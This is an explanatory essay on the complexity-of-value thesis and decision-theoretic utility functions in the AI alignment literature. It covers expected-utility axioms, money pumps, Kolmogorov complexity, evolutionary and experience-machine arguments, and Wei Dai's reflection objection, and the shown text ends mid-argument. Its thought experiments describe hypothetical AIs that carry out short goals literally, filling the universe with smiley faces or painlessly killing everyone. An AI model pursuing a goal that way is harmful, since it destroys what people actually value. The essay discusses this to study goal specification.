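# The complexity of human values and the claim that the utility function is not up for grabs

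## Utility functions, terminal values and the two claims

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule captures what human beings value. It comes from the early literature on AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people would want. Writers in that field often pair it with a second thesis, expressed in the saying "the utility function is not up for grabs." A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent with consistent preferences prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, meaning the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability.

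The first claim is that people value many things for their own sake, including happiness, knowledge, friendship and freedom, and that none of these reduces to the others. A full description of what people value would therefore be long, and any single principle would leave something out.

The second claim is that people can use rationality to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. Wanting to reach a conclusion does not justify changing one's values so that the conclusion follows. *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, allows two exceptions. A person may be wrong about what she wants, or the things she thinks she wants may be inconsistent. An early version of the entry included only the second exception, and Vladimir Nesov, one of its editors, later added the first.

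Both claims apply to a reformer who proposes a simple morality, such as the view that only pleasure matters. If she means that people already value only pleasure, the first claim counts against her. If she grants that people value other things too and asks them to stop, she is asking them to change their values, and according to the second claim, rationality cannot require that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the complexity of value a major theme of his writing on AI, complains in *Fake Utility Functions* about people who think they have discovered "the One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values derive. The ones he meets usually want to program it into a superintelligence.

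The reformer can reply that people are mistaken about their own values, which is one of the two exceptions, or that morality draws on only some of what people value. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* concedes that the second position is coherent and that the morally relevant values may form a set small enough to state.

### Preferences, lotteries and the theorem

Decision theory starts from preferences and derives numbers from them. An outcome is a way things may turn out, and an agent prefers one outcome to another when she judges it more desirable. If she can rank a finite list of outcomes without her preferences forming a cycle, numbers can represent the ranking, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers.

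Ordinal utilities record only the order of an agent's preferences, which is not enough to guide choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

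John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by looking at preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They asked the agent's preferences to meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
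3. Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
4. Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she likes a gamble on A at least as much as the same gamble on B, whatever the prize is when the gamble fails.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, where each outcome Oᵢ has probability pᵢ. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero, so the scale and zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent need not calculate anything, as long as her preferences are consistent enough that an observer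 could describe her as maximising expected utility.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If we instead set u(A) = 15 and u(C) = 5, then u(B) = 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, which is again three tenths of the way from u(C) to u(A). That proportion reflects the agent's preferences, but the ratio of u(A) to u(B) depends on the choice of scale, since it is more than three on the first scale and less than two on the second.

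This calculation does not depend on what A, B and C are. They could be a long life among friends, a long life alone and an early death, or a million paperclips, 300,000 paperclips and none. An agent who ranked all lotteries over the three in the opposite order would also satisfy the axioms, with the sign of every utility reversed. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

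The second claim relies on this part of decision theory, which supports it less than the slogan suggests. The theorem concerns one set of preferences at one time and has no rule for or against moving from one utility function to another. Two readers of the slogan drew opposite conclusions from this. On *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs*, LessWrong's discussion page for the wiki entry, DanielLC objected in 2012 that the utility function *is* up for grabs, because evidence and prior probabilities determine a reasoner's conclusions, whereas she can have her own utility function. Nesov replied that the utility function is like the prior, the probability a reasoner starts from before she sees the evidence, in that it is part of the problem statement and she cannot change it. Both can be right, because DanielLC's point is that decision theory permits any utility function, and Nesov's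 is that an agent who already has one cannot choose again. The theorem does not establish Nesov's point, so that point needs a separate argument.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for accepting the transitivity axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an agent whose preferences run in a circle. *Decision Theory FAQ*, by crazy88 and a co-author, uses an example with three novels from the decision theorist Martin Peterson. A reader prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. She starts with z, trades it to a friend for y, and then trades y for x. The friend then offers her z in return for x and one cent. She prefers z to x by enough to pay the cent, so she accepts and ends up with her original novel and one cent less. After a billion rounds, she has lost ten million dollars.

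The argument assumes that the reader will trade whenever she prefers what is on offer, and that she does not look ahead to the end of the series. If both assumptions hold, her preferences are defective by her own standards, since she ends up with less of something she wants and gains nothing in return. But reversing any one of the three preferences would break the circle, and each reversal puts a different novel at the top. The money pump shows that she needs to change a preference but not which one, so even the exception for inconsistency gives a reformer little help in arguing for one particular set of values.

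The remaining axioms are more open to doubt. Completeness requires an agent to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that a rational agent must have a view on that. Continuity seems to imply that a person would risk her life for ten dollars if the chance of dying were small enough. Many people reject this, though most of them would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

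### Utility is not welfare

The word "utility" has an older use that causes much confusion. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare across everyone affected, and they often call that welfare utility. In decision theory, however, a utility function represents one agent's preferences. If a woman prefers that her grandchildren prosper after her death, her utility function gives that outcome a high number, though she will never feel any happiness from it.

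A utilitarian cannot simply add up decision-theoretic utilities across people either. Each person's scale and zero point are arbitrary, so without further assumptions there is no fact about whether one person's unit equals another's. Two people might rank every lottery the same way even though one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. Even for one person, the numbers are derived from choices between gambles and may not measure how good anything is for her. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing these utilities with the earlier notion of utility in situations without risk.

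Having a utility function does not make an agent selfish or utilitarian. An agent who refuses to lie can treat "I lied" as a feature of some outcomes and rank those outcomes low.

### Terminal values and the length of a description

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent values for what it leads to. Most people want money instrumentally. Similarly, a patient who wants a medicine will stop wanting it when she learns that it does not work. Her terminal value, perhaps health, has not changed, but her view of the means has. Much apparent change in values is of this kind, and it is compatible with both claims, which are about terminal values. LessWrong treats these as the human equivalent of a utility function.

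The first claim can be stated precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, an idea from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that prints it. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times is a thousand characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no such shortcut, so the shortest program is essentially "print" followed by the entire record. Mathematicians call such a string incompressible.

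Most strings can be compressed little or not at all, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The Alignment Forum's article *complexity of value* gives the same figure for 1,000-byte strings that shrink by ten bytes, but ten bytes are 80 bits, so the true share is below one in 10²³. The article treats the rarity of compressible strings as a reason to expect that clever attempts to compress human values will fail. However, the count applies to strings picked at random. Evolution and culture shaped human values, and the two sides disagree about how closely those values resemble a random string.

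Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The same article adds two qualifications. The thesis concerns an AI that cannot learn more by observing or asking people after it is built. It also excludes short programs that would take too much computation to run. For example, a very small program might in principle identify human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. Such a program would be useless in practice, but it would make human values simple under the strict definition of Kolmogorov complexity.

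The orthogonality thesis, often discussed alongside these two claims, is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical, extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is compatible with this, since preferences about paperclips can be consistent, but it does not establish that such a machine could exist or that anyone's methods would produce one. Orthogonality does not imply that human values are complex, because a builder would have to put in the right goal even if it took one line of code. Complexity of value is the additional claim that specifying that goal is hard.

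### People do not have utility functions

People's preferences are inconsistent, so strictly speaking nobody has a utility function. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. crazy88 and a co-author give a version in which the first choice is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and the second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. In experiments, many people choose the certain $24,000 in the first case and the chance of $27,000 in the second.

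No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first choice requires u($24,000) to be greater than 33/34 × u($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000), the reverse of what the second choice requires. Savage thought the independence axiom was right and people who made both choices were wrong. Others have thought hard about the case and still find the pattern reasonable. Describing the outcomes more finely can make the choices consistent, by treating "nothing, when I could have had $24,000 for sure" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". But if any such redescription is allowed, the theory rules out almost no behaviour.

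*Utility Functions*, by Lauren, Multicore and colleagues, says the concept works poorly for individual humans, whose drives are not coherent. *Against utility functions* goes further and proposes reserving the term for computer programs. A reply to that post defends the concept as an ideal for human rationality. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* similarly argues that utility theory is about what people can coherently value on reflection and was never a good account of how they behave. This defence is reasonable, but it makes "your utility function" the name of an idealisation, so someone has to specify which idealisation is meant.

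The two main candidates are a person's apparent values, which her present behaviour, feelings and statements suggest she holds, and her endorsed values, which she would stand by after full information and reflection. Another commenter in the same discussion illustrates the difference with his love for his children and his liking for chocolate. At any given moment he is much more likely to be fed up with his children than with chocolate, so a machine that looked only for steady preferences might rank chocolate higher. He wants the machine to respect his greater but less consistent preference for his children.

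Suppose a man reflects on his principle that one must always keep a promise. He also judges that he would be right to miss a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital. He can weaken the principle or give up the judgement, and either change may unsettle his other beliefs. If he adjusts his general principles and his judgements about cases to one another until they fit, he reaches what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

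It is an open question whether people would reach such a state, and whether their values would then be consistent enough for a utility function. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists as a separate hypothesis that a given person's values would converge to some utility function, given enough time and resources for reflection. This could hold for some people and not others. If it is false for a given person, "her utility function" does not refer to anything definite, even as an idealisation, and it is hard to say what would count as leaving it alone.

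## The case that human values do not reduce to a simple rule

The complexity thesis is about how much one would have to write down to describe the values a person has now, whether or not they would settle into one utility function on reflection. Yudkowsky argued for it in a series of posts in November and December 2007. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he treats it as a plain fact about human beings. A mother loves her daughter without deducing from some other value that she ought to, and the daughter's love for her mother is a separate desire that does not follow from the mother's. He compares hoping to find a simple utility function for human morality to hoping to compress a large computer file to 10 bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 files.

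The Alignment Forum's *complexity of value*, which first appeared on the website Arbital, claims that if an AI could learn nothing more from people once it was built, its goals would need to contain a great deal of information for the result to be acceptable.

The psychological claim is that people have many terminal values, none reducible to the others. The design claim is that no short goal, written into a powerful AI, would bring about enough of what people value. Either claim could be true without the other. People might have many terminal values, but some short goal might happen to produce most of what they want as a by-product. Or people might want only happiness, but a usable definition of happiness might run to thousands of pages.

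### The evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how people could have come to want so many things. Natural selection favours genes by one measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including copies that pass on through its relatives. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection spread genes only according to their effect on fitness.
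2. Most animals cannot foresee what will affect their fitness. Selection therefore favoured brains that found certain things rewarding, such as food, sex, nests, allies and helping siblings, because those things had usually gone with leaving more descendants.
3. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get what they already found rewarding. Their brains did not check whether it would still lead to descendants.
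4. So people have many separate desires, and there is no reason to expect these to reduce to fitness or to one another.

An animal that cannot plan for winter can still find fat delicious, and for most of history that was enough to keep it alive until spring. People still enjoy fat where food is plentiful and eating it does harm. People also enjoy sex with contraception, which would make no sense if they wanted only descendants.

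Yudkowsky grants that an organism could desire only fitness. It would not need hunger, because it would eat as soon as it learned that starvation prevents reproduction, and it would give up sweets once they became harmful. But natural selection cannot redesign a brain from scratch. Brains already had rewards when they evolved the ability to plan, and adding planning was a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal. Planning also evolved long before biologists worked out the concept of inclusive fitness in the twentieth century.

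Someone who thinks people get most of their values from upbringing and experience will doubt premise 2. If they are right, the account of where values come from would change, but the description of those values would be no shorter unless upbringing tends to teach one simple thing.

The argument works well against the idea that people really want to maximise their descendants, but it is weaker against a hedonist, who holds that people want only pleasure. She can accept the first three premises and say that evolution gave people many sources of pleasure but only one desire, the desire for more pleasure. Some neuroscience seems to support her view. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, report that the firing rates of neurons in the primate brain encode how much the animal expects to value each available action. This suggests that the brain compares very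 different options on a common scale.

However, people can compare options on a common scale without pursuing a common goal, just as a shopper can compare bread and shoes by price without wanting either for the sake of money. Muehlhauser and Helm take the neuroscience to support complexity, because the brain values options through at least two systems that can disagree. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other plans towards a represented goal. This shows that the process of valuing is complicated, but leaves open whether it serves one end or many. Answering the hedonist requires asking whether people would accept pleasure without the things that normally cause it.

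### Happiness and the experience machine

The futurist Greg Stock once told Yudkowsky that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take the pills, which surprised Stock.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that a person can care about several effects of the same action. Discovery makes scientists happy, but it does not follow that they pursue it only for the happiness. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only thing that matters in every decision, not just that it always matters. In his view, the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it. He does not claim that discoveries or works of art have value apart from anyone's experience, and he would see no value in a screensaver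 that produced beautiful pictures in a locked room.

A hedonist can reply that someone who does not want the pill would still be better off taking it. What a person wants may be bad for her, as when she keeps up a grudge that makes her miserable. This is a coherent defence of hedonism as a theory of welfare, but a hedonist who makes it concedes that people value things other than pleasure.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, so vivid that she would not know she was floating in a tank. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, which life in the tank would mostly prevent.

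Surveys support his prediction. When the philosopher Dan Weijers asked participants Nozick's question in a study published in 2014, 84% said they would not connect. But status quo bias could also explain such answers. People tend to prefer the situation they believe they are already in, and Nozick's question asks them to give up their whole lives.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine a stranger at the door who tells them they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can return to their real lives, or stay connected and forget the conversation. In one version, they learn that they are really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay. In another, they learn only that their real lives are quite unlike the ones they know, and 46% chose to stay. In a third, they learn that they are really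 multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half chose to stay.

In De Brigard's version, about half of the participants chose to stay in the machine even with a fortune waiting outside. Most should have left if people refused Nozick's machine because they cared above all about living in the real world. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and wording, but it suggests that much of the refusal in the original case comes from attachment to the life one already has. If so, the original result is much weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks.

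It does not become evidence for hedonism, though. Students who chose to stay may have wanted to keep their friends and plans, which is not the same as wanting pleasure. Status quo bias also cannot explain why 54% left for a real life they knew nothing about, since the bias favours staying. Some of them may have been curious or hoped for a more pleasant life outside, but the simplest reading is that many gave reality some weight. Weijers later designed a scenario meant to remove the bias, and concluded that people's answers gave no strong reason to accept or reject theories on which only experience matters.

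All of this evidence consists of what people say about imaginary choices, and people are unreliable at reporting their own motives. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained their choice, for instance by praising the smile of a woman they had not picked. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that values are hard to specify, which supports the design claim. But the experiment should also make us cautious about the psychological claim, since much of the case for it rests on people's reports that they want freedom or truth for its own sake.

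The psychological claim holds as long as people give some weight to something besides pleasure, and on balance the experiments suggest that they do. Even a divided result matters for the design claim, because an AI with the goal of giving everyone pleasant experiences would have to connect everyone to the experience machine, including the large share of people who say they would refuse.

### Lists of goods and duties

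Philosophers who hold that there are several basic values are called pluralists, and their work long predates concerns about AI. In his textbook *Ethics*, the American moral philosopher William Frankena gave a well-known list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life and health, pleasure and happiness, knowledge and wisdom, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of good and bad things, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky (2011) cites the list in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

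A monist, who thinks there is only one basic value, will say that people value most things on the list because they lead to something else on it. *complexity of value* proposes testing this by asking whether a more powerful agent would have a better way to produce that other thing. Suppose someone says that people want freedom because it makes them happy. Giving a person a little more freedom often does make her a little happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness and had little power might well promote freedom. A more powerful agent could produce more happiness by making a large number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks that outcome is missing something wants freedom, or some other item on the list, for more than its effect on happiness.

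Yudkowsky has a related test, which looks at the direction in which a monist argues. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he imagines someone who thinks a superintelligence should maximise complexity. Asked about a mother's love for her children, this person replies that the superintelligence would notice how complex the relationship is and encourage it. But a superintelligence that maximised complexity could surely find something more complex than a family to encourage instead. The reply also shows that the person cares about parental love, because they defend complexity by its contribution to that love. Someone who valued only complexity would argue in the other direction, and would be content to see parental love replaced by something more complex.

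The British philosopher W. D. Ross was a pluralist about duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed duties to keep promises, to make up for wrongs, to return favours, to distribute happiness justly, to help others, to improve oneself and to avoid doing harm. Each duty counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but another can outweigh it. Ross thought that no general rule settles which duty takes priority, so a person has to judge each case.

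Pluralism does not by itself make values complex in the sense of requiring a long description. Ross listed only seven duties, and if they had fixed weights and clear definitions, a short program could apply them. The length could come from the content of each item, because "friendship" or "harm" covers good and bad cases that no short definition separates. It could also come from how the items are weighed against each other. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a man would give to save his mother's life. He would accept the death of the family dog, though he would rather avoid it. Would he accept the death of a convicted murderer, or of two? Would he accept the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and would that depend on whether she had a terminal illness? If Ross was right that no rule generates the answers, then a description of the man's values has to include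 the answers themselves or the faculty that produces them.

Pluralists also disagree about whether a utility function can capture all these values. Yudkowsky sees no difficulty, since a utility function can have any number of terms. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that when objectives are independent and irreducible, theorems already proved in ethics show that any formula combining them violates some strong moral intuition. He concludes that an advanced AI should not have a utility function in the strict sense.

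### The argument from failed proposals

The most vivid case for complexity imagines that someone has given a short goal to a machine that carries it out literally. In outline:

1. A sufficiently powerful machine with a literal goal brings about whatever satisfies the goal best, whether or not anyone had that outcome in mind.
2. For each short definition of a good life that people have proposed, the outcome that satisfies it best is one that almost everyone rejects.
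3. Each repair adds a fact about what people want that the earlier definition did not imply.
4. So an adequate definition would be a long series of such facts.

*complexity of value* illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs, each of which receives a high reward number. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a human being in a simulated world. The programmer then has to explain that true beliefs matter and that relationships should be with real people. The AI asks what a good relationship is, which nothing the programmer has said so far answers. The article calls this example very bad but says it may still convey the intuition.

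Muehlhauser and Helm apply the method to moral theories. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one set of moral principles across the universe for ever. It is named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best moment. A more exact definition of pleasure does not help much. Neuroscientists think certain brain regions add a pleasant "gloss" to sensations, so a machine could alter people's brains to add as much gloss as possible to lying still on the ground. If the principle is to minimise suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it is to satisfy people's desires, the genie can change those desires more easily than it can satisfy them, especially since they conflict with one another.

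The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, for example, suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and could then pursue it. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, repeats his objection that such a machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard had replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it. That is a fair answer to the example, but a machine could also produce real smiles with drugs or surgery, and Hibbard would need a further condition to exclude those.

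*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, an unintelligent device that resets time until it gets an outcome that suits its settings. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. An outcome with probability p and reset probability r has a final probability proportional to p × (1 − r). For a fair coin, with a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the odds become 0.5 × 0.99 to 0.5 × 0.01, or 99 to 1, in favour of tails. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, makes resets less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

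He wanted her alive, unhurt, free of trauma and in touch with her family, and distance from the building measured none of that. People do not notice how much they leave out of a phrase like "get my mother out", because they never consider the plans they would find horrible. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it contains all of a person's morality. He adds that a full description of that morality would be finite, because brains are finite, but not necessarily small.

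The outcome in this example depends on how hard the device pushes. Suppose a firefighter had a one in ten chance of carrying the mother out, and the building had a one in a million chance of exploding. If the pump reset time only while she was inside, a rescue would still be 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. Even if the pump never reset an explosion, an explosion would become more likely than a rescue only if the pump reset more than 99.999% of rescues. A rough goal and a gentle push will mostly produce ordinary outcomes. But this helps only where an ordinary outcome is good enough, and people who want a superintelligence usually want it for things nobody has managed before.

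Premise 2 is also weak because it generalises from a limited number of attempts. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They name more than a dozen they have not examined, including Ross's duties, and invite readers to test these themselves. A committed hedonist may also deny that the universe of tiny blissful minds is a failure, and call people's horror at it a prejudice. The only reply available is that most people share the horror.

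Failed proposals support the design claim better than the psychological one. Even if people valued only happiness, it would have to be defined in a way that excludes the learning programs with their high reward numbers, because it is doubtful that those programs feel anything. The later steps, where the programmer asks for true beliefs and real relationships, are relevant to the psychological claim, but they rely on the same intuitions as the experience machine.

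Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024 because people were citing the post as proof that he had thought it would be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He denies having claimed that. The post is about how much information it takes to specify what a machine would have to want. A superintelligence could understand that nobody wants a drugged smile and still keep producing drugged smiles. Whether a machine that learned human values from examples would also come to share them is a separate question.

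### The argument from improbability

Defenders of the thesis also have an argument that does not depend on any particular proposal:

1. Of all the value systems that a mind could have, only a few are simple when one states them in full, without pointing to anything in the world.
2. A mind is likely to have one of those few only if whatever produced it favoured simple values, as an engineer would who built it around an explicit goal.
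3. Nothing of the kind produced human brains, which are full of accidental detail.
4. So, without strong evidence to the contrary, one should expect human values not to be simple.

According to this argument, anyone who thinks that a brain's vast store of detail adds up to one short principle has the burden of explaining how that came about. The reasoning is the same as for the air in a room. Expecting the air to be spread throughout the room takes no special theory, because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements put all the molecules in one corner.

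Premise 1 is true but, like the count of compressible strings, it matters only if human values resemble a random draw, which premises 2 and 3 have to establish. Their step from brains to values is too quick, because a complex mechanism can have a purpose that is simple to describe. A heart is a complicated organ, for example, but a few words are enough to say that it pumps blood. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, similarly objects that much of the brain's detail may be irrelevant to what people would want on reflection.

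*complexity of value* contrasts learning values with learning to reason about facts. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit or which snakes are poisonous, and people later used the same brains to work out general relativity. The article explains this by saying that finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. A creature that gets enough everyday questions right will have picked up some of that core and can apply it to questions its ancestors never faced. The article says values have no such core. An AI that behaved well on one set of moral problems might therefore fail on a new kind, whereas an AI that reasoned well about one set of facts would probably also reason well about others.

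If that is right about truth, the same untidy evolutionary process, working on the same brains, did produce something with a short description, so Premise 3 alone cannot rule out a short description of values. A defender can answer that the world corrects false beliefs of every kind in the same way, so one general method works everywhere, while selection rewarded a taste for sugar and a love of children separately. That is a good answer, but it repeats the evolutionary argument. The improbability argument gives a reason to doubt at the outset that values are simple, but the evidence that this doubt is justified has to come from elsewhere.

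The phrase "without pointing to anything in the world" is an important limit on the design claim. A programmer might try to give an AI the goal of finding out what people want and doing it. That goal is short, at least in English, because it leaves the detail in people's heads. *complexity of value* calls this a "meta" solution and exempts it from the thesis, which covers only goals that describe the desired world directly. The improbability argument is therefore not an objection to such a goal, however complex human values are.

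One commenter on the article doubts that the degree of complexity should much affect what people do. He argues that what matters is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to one exact statement of what they want, and that they plainly are not. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to give a machine that goal permanently. The reply is that complexity matters for smaller jobs too. With a simple and reliable way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, people could safely use a powerful machine for limited tasks and put off the large questions about their future. Otherwise, they may have trouble even getting it to paint every car pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars.

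## The reply that values may be simple after reflection

The arguments for complexity mostly describe what people want now, and in 2011 Wei Dai objected on LessWrong that this may be the wrong thing to look at. He granted that evolution left people with many separate desires, which make their apparent values complex. But he suggested that a person's actual values may be the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, and that by then she may have discarded much of what she now does and feels as mere behaviour. Some of it is easy to discard, since hardly anyone thinks an ideal future must preserve the random cursing of a person with Tourette's syndrome, or the exact ease with which some people become addicted to gambling. Dai saw no argument, from evolution or anywhere else, that enough of the rest would survive to keep a person's values complex.

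He had doubts about reflective equilibrium himself, because it may not be unique or well defined. He used it only as one example of what "actual values" might mean, and the objection works with any account on which people can be wrong about what they value.

### Reasons for keeping a value

A commenter asked Dai whether he would really give up boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimise his life too hard. Dai thought he might. He had boredom as an emotion, but he saw no clear reason to turn it into a preference, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He then asked himself why he might not want a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over. The reason seemed to be that he disliked things that are too easy. The only source he could find for that dislike was a wish to show other people that he liked a challenge, and he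 did not want to base his preferences on that.

Dai concluded that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words. People start with intuitions and have to construct preferences out of them, so a candidate stays out unless they find a reason to include it.

This test is very demanding. Dai said that when he thought about sympathy for long enough, it became unclear why he would want to keep that either. Someone who asks why she should want pleasure may likewise find no reason except that it feels good. If reasons can stop at pleasure, they can presumably also stop at sympathy. Similarly, another commenter thought the desires for varied experience and for the protection of loved ones were not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to act on, so someone who reflected would probably keep both those desires and hedonism, or neither.

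That commenter also expected many complex values to survive because holding them makes the prospect of losing them seem bad. A mother who wonders whether to stop loving her daughter foresees a neglected child, which seems terrible to her because she still loves her daughter. A taste for sugar isn't protected in this way, since liking sugar doesn't make a future without the liking seem bad. Someone objected that many beliefs also lead people to keep them, which is no reason to hold them. But such beliefs can still be false, and it is disputed whether a terminal value can be. In any case, Dai's suggestion was partly a prediction about what people would discard, and the commenter's point is a good reply to that prediction.

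A later commenter doubted that reflection discards many desires. He approved more of writing his novel than of reading funny websites, so he wanted the websites to stop getting in the way, but he didn't mind them after a good day's writing. On this view, reflection ranks desires by priority and leaves most of them in place. He also remembered deciding, after some thought, that the approving part of him was a prude and that he should have more fun.

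These replies make it likely that many people would keep complex values, but they do not show that everyone would. Some people already feel strongly that their values ought to be simple, and reflection may make their values simple, since its outcome depends partly on its starting point. Dai thought the evolutionary argument, if sound, should have shown such people to be objectively mistaken. Without it, a defender of complexity may be able to say only that these people's plans would be bad by the defender's own values. This weakens the claim that human values are complex, which would then cover most people rather than all.

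### Complex values and complex futures

Some people reject simple values because they picture a monotonous future. Dai had argued in an earlier post that the complexity of values differs from the complexity of the future they produce. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and a far stronger desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. While the alien cannot do this, it lives much like a human. If it passes its values on to a superintelligence, the universe becomes very simple, although the alien's values are more complex than ours.

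Dai suspected that people might resemble the alien, with most of their desires easy to satisfy using a galaxy's resources and only a few that no amount could satisfy. Suppose one planet's resources can satisfy all of a person's desires for friendship, art and adventure, which are together worth 100 units to her. Every other planet adds one unit by serving a desire that can never be fully satisfied. With ten billion planets, the best future is worth 10,000,000,099 units. A machine that pursued only the insatiable desire would achieve 10,000,000,000, a loss of about one part in a hundred million.

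That calculation adds the values together, and Dai noted that his argument depends on this. If the inexhaustible desire is for pleasure, and pleasure is worth nothing to her without friendship, the two values multiply. The same machine would then produce a future worth zero. Dai proposed investigating the idea before anyone chose a method for giving an AI its values, and worried that people might use it to excuse their own favourite principle.

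The opposite mistake is to infer complex values from a complex result. The aim of winning at go takes one sentence to state, but pursuing it has produced an enormous body of strategy. In the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which a few rules determine which squares on a grid are "alive" at each step, one pattern of only five live squares changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. So a person who wants a rich and varied future might have only one terminal value, which that variety serves.

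Such results are less complex in Kolmogorov's sense than they look. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a program can check each one and print the one with the highest utility. That program is roughly as long as a description of the possible outcomes plus the utility function, so a short goal can produce an outcome that looks intricate but has a short description. However, people who want a complex future do not usually care about description length. They want conscious minds that live in societies, and a machine that maximised pleasure could build a lot of elaborate equipment without producing any such minds.

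### The case for a single value

Dai did not say which simple value people might end up with. The candidate with the longest history is pleasure, and hedonists have a positive case for it that does not rely on anyone's unusual intuitions. One version has three steps:

1. Something is good only if it advances somebody's interests.
2. Only an increase in a person's well-being advances her interests.
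3. A person's well-being consists only in the quality of her experiences.

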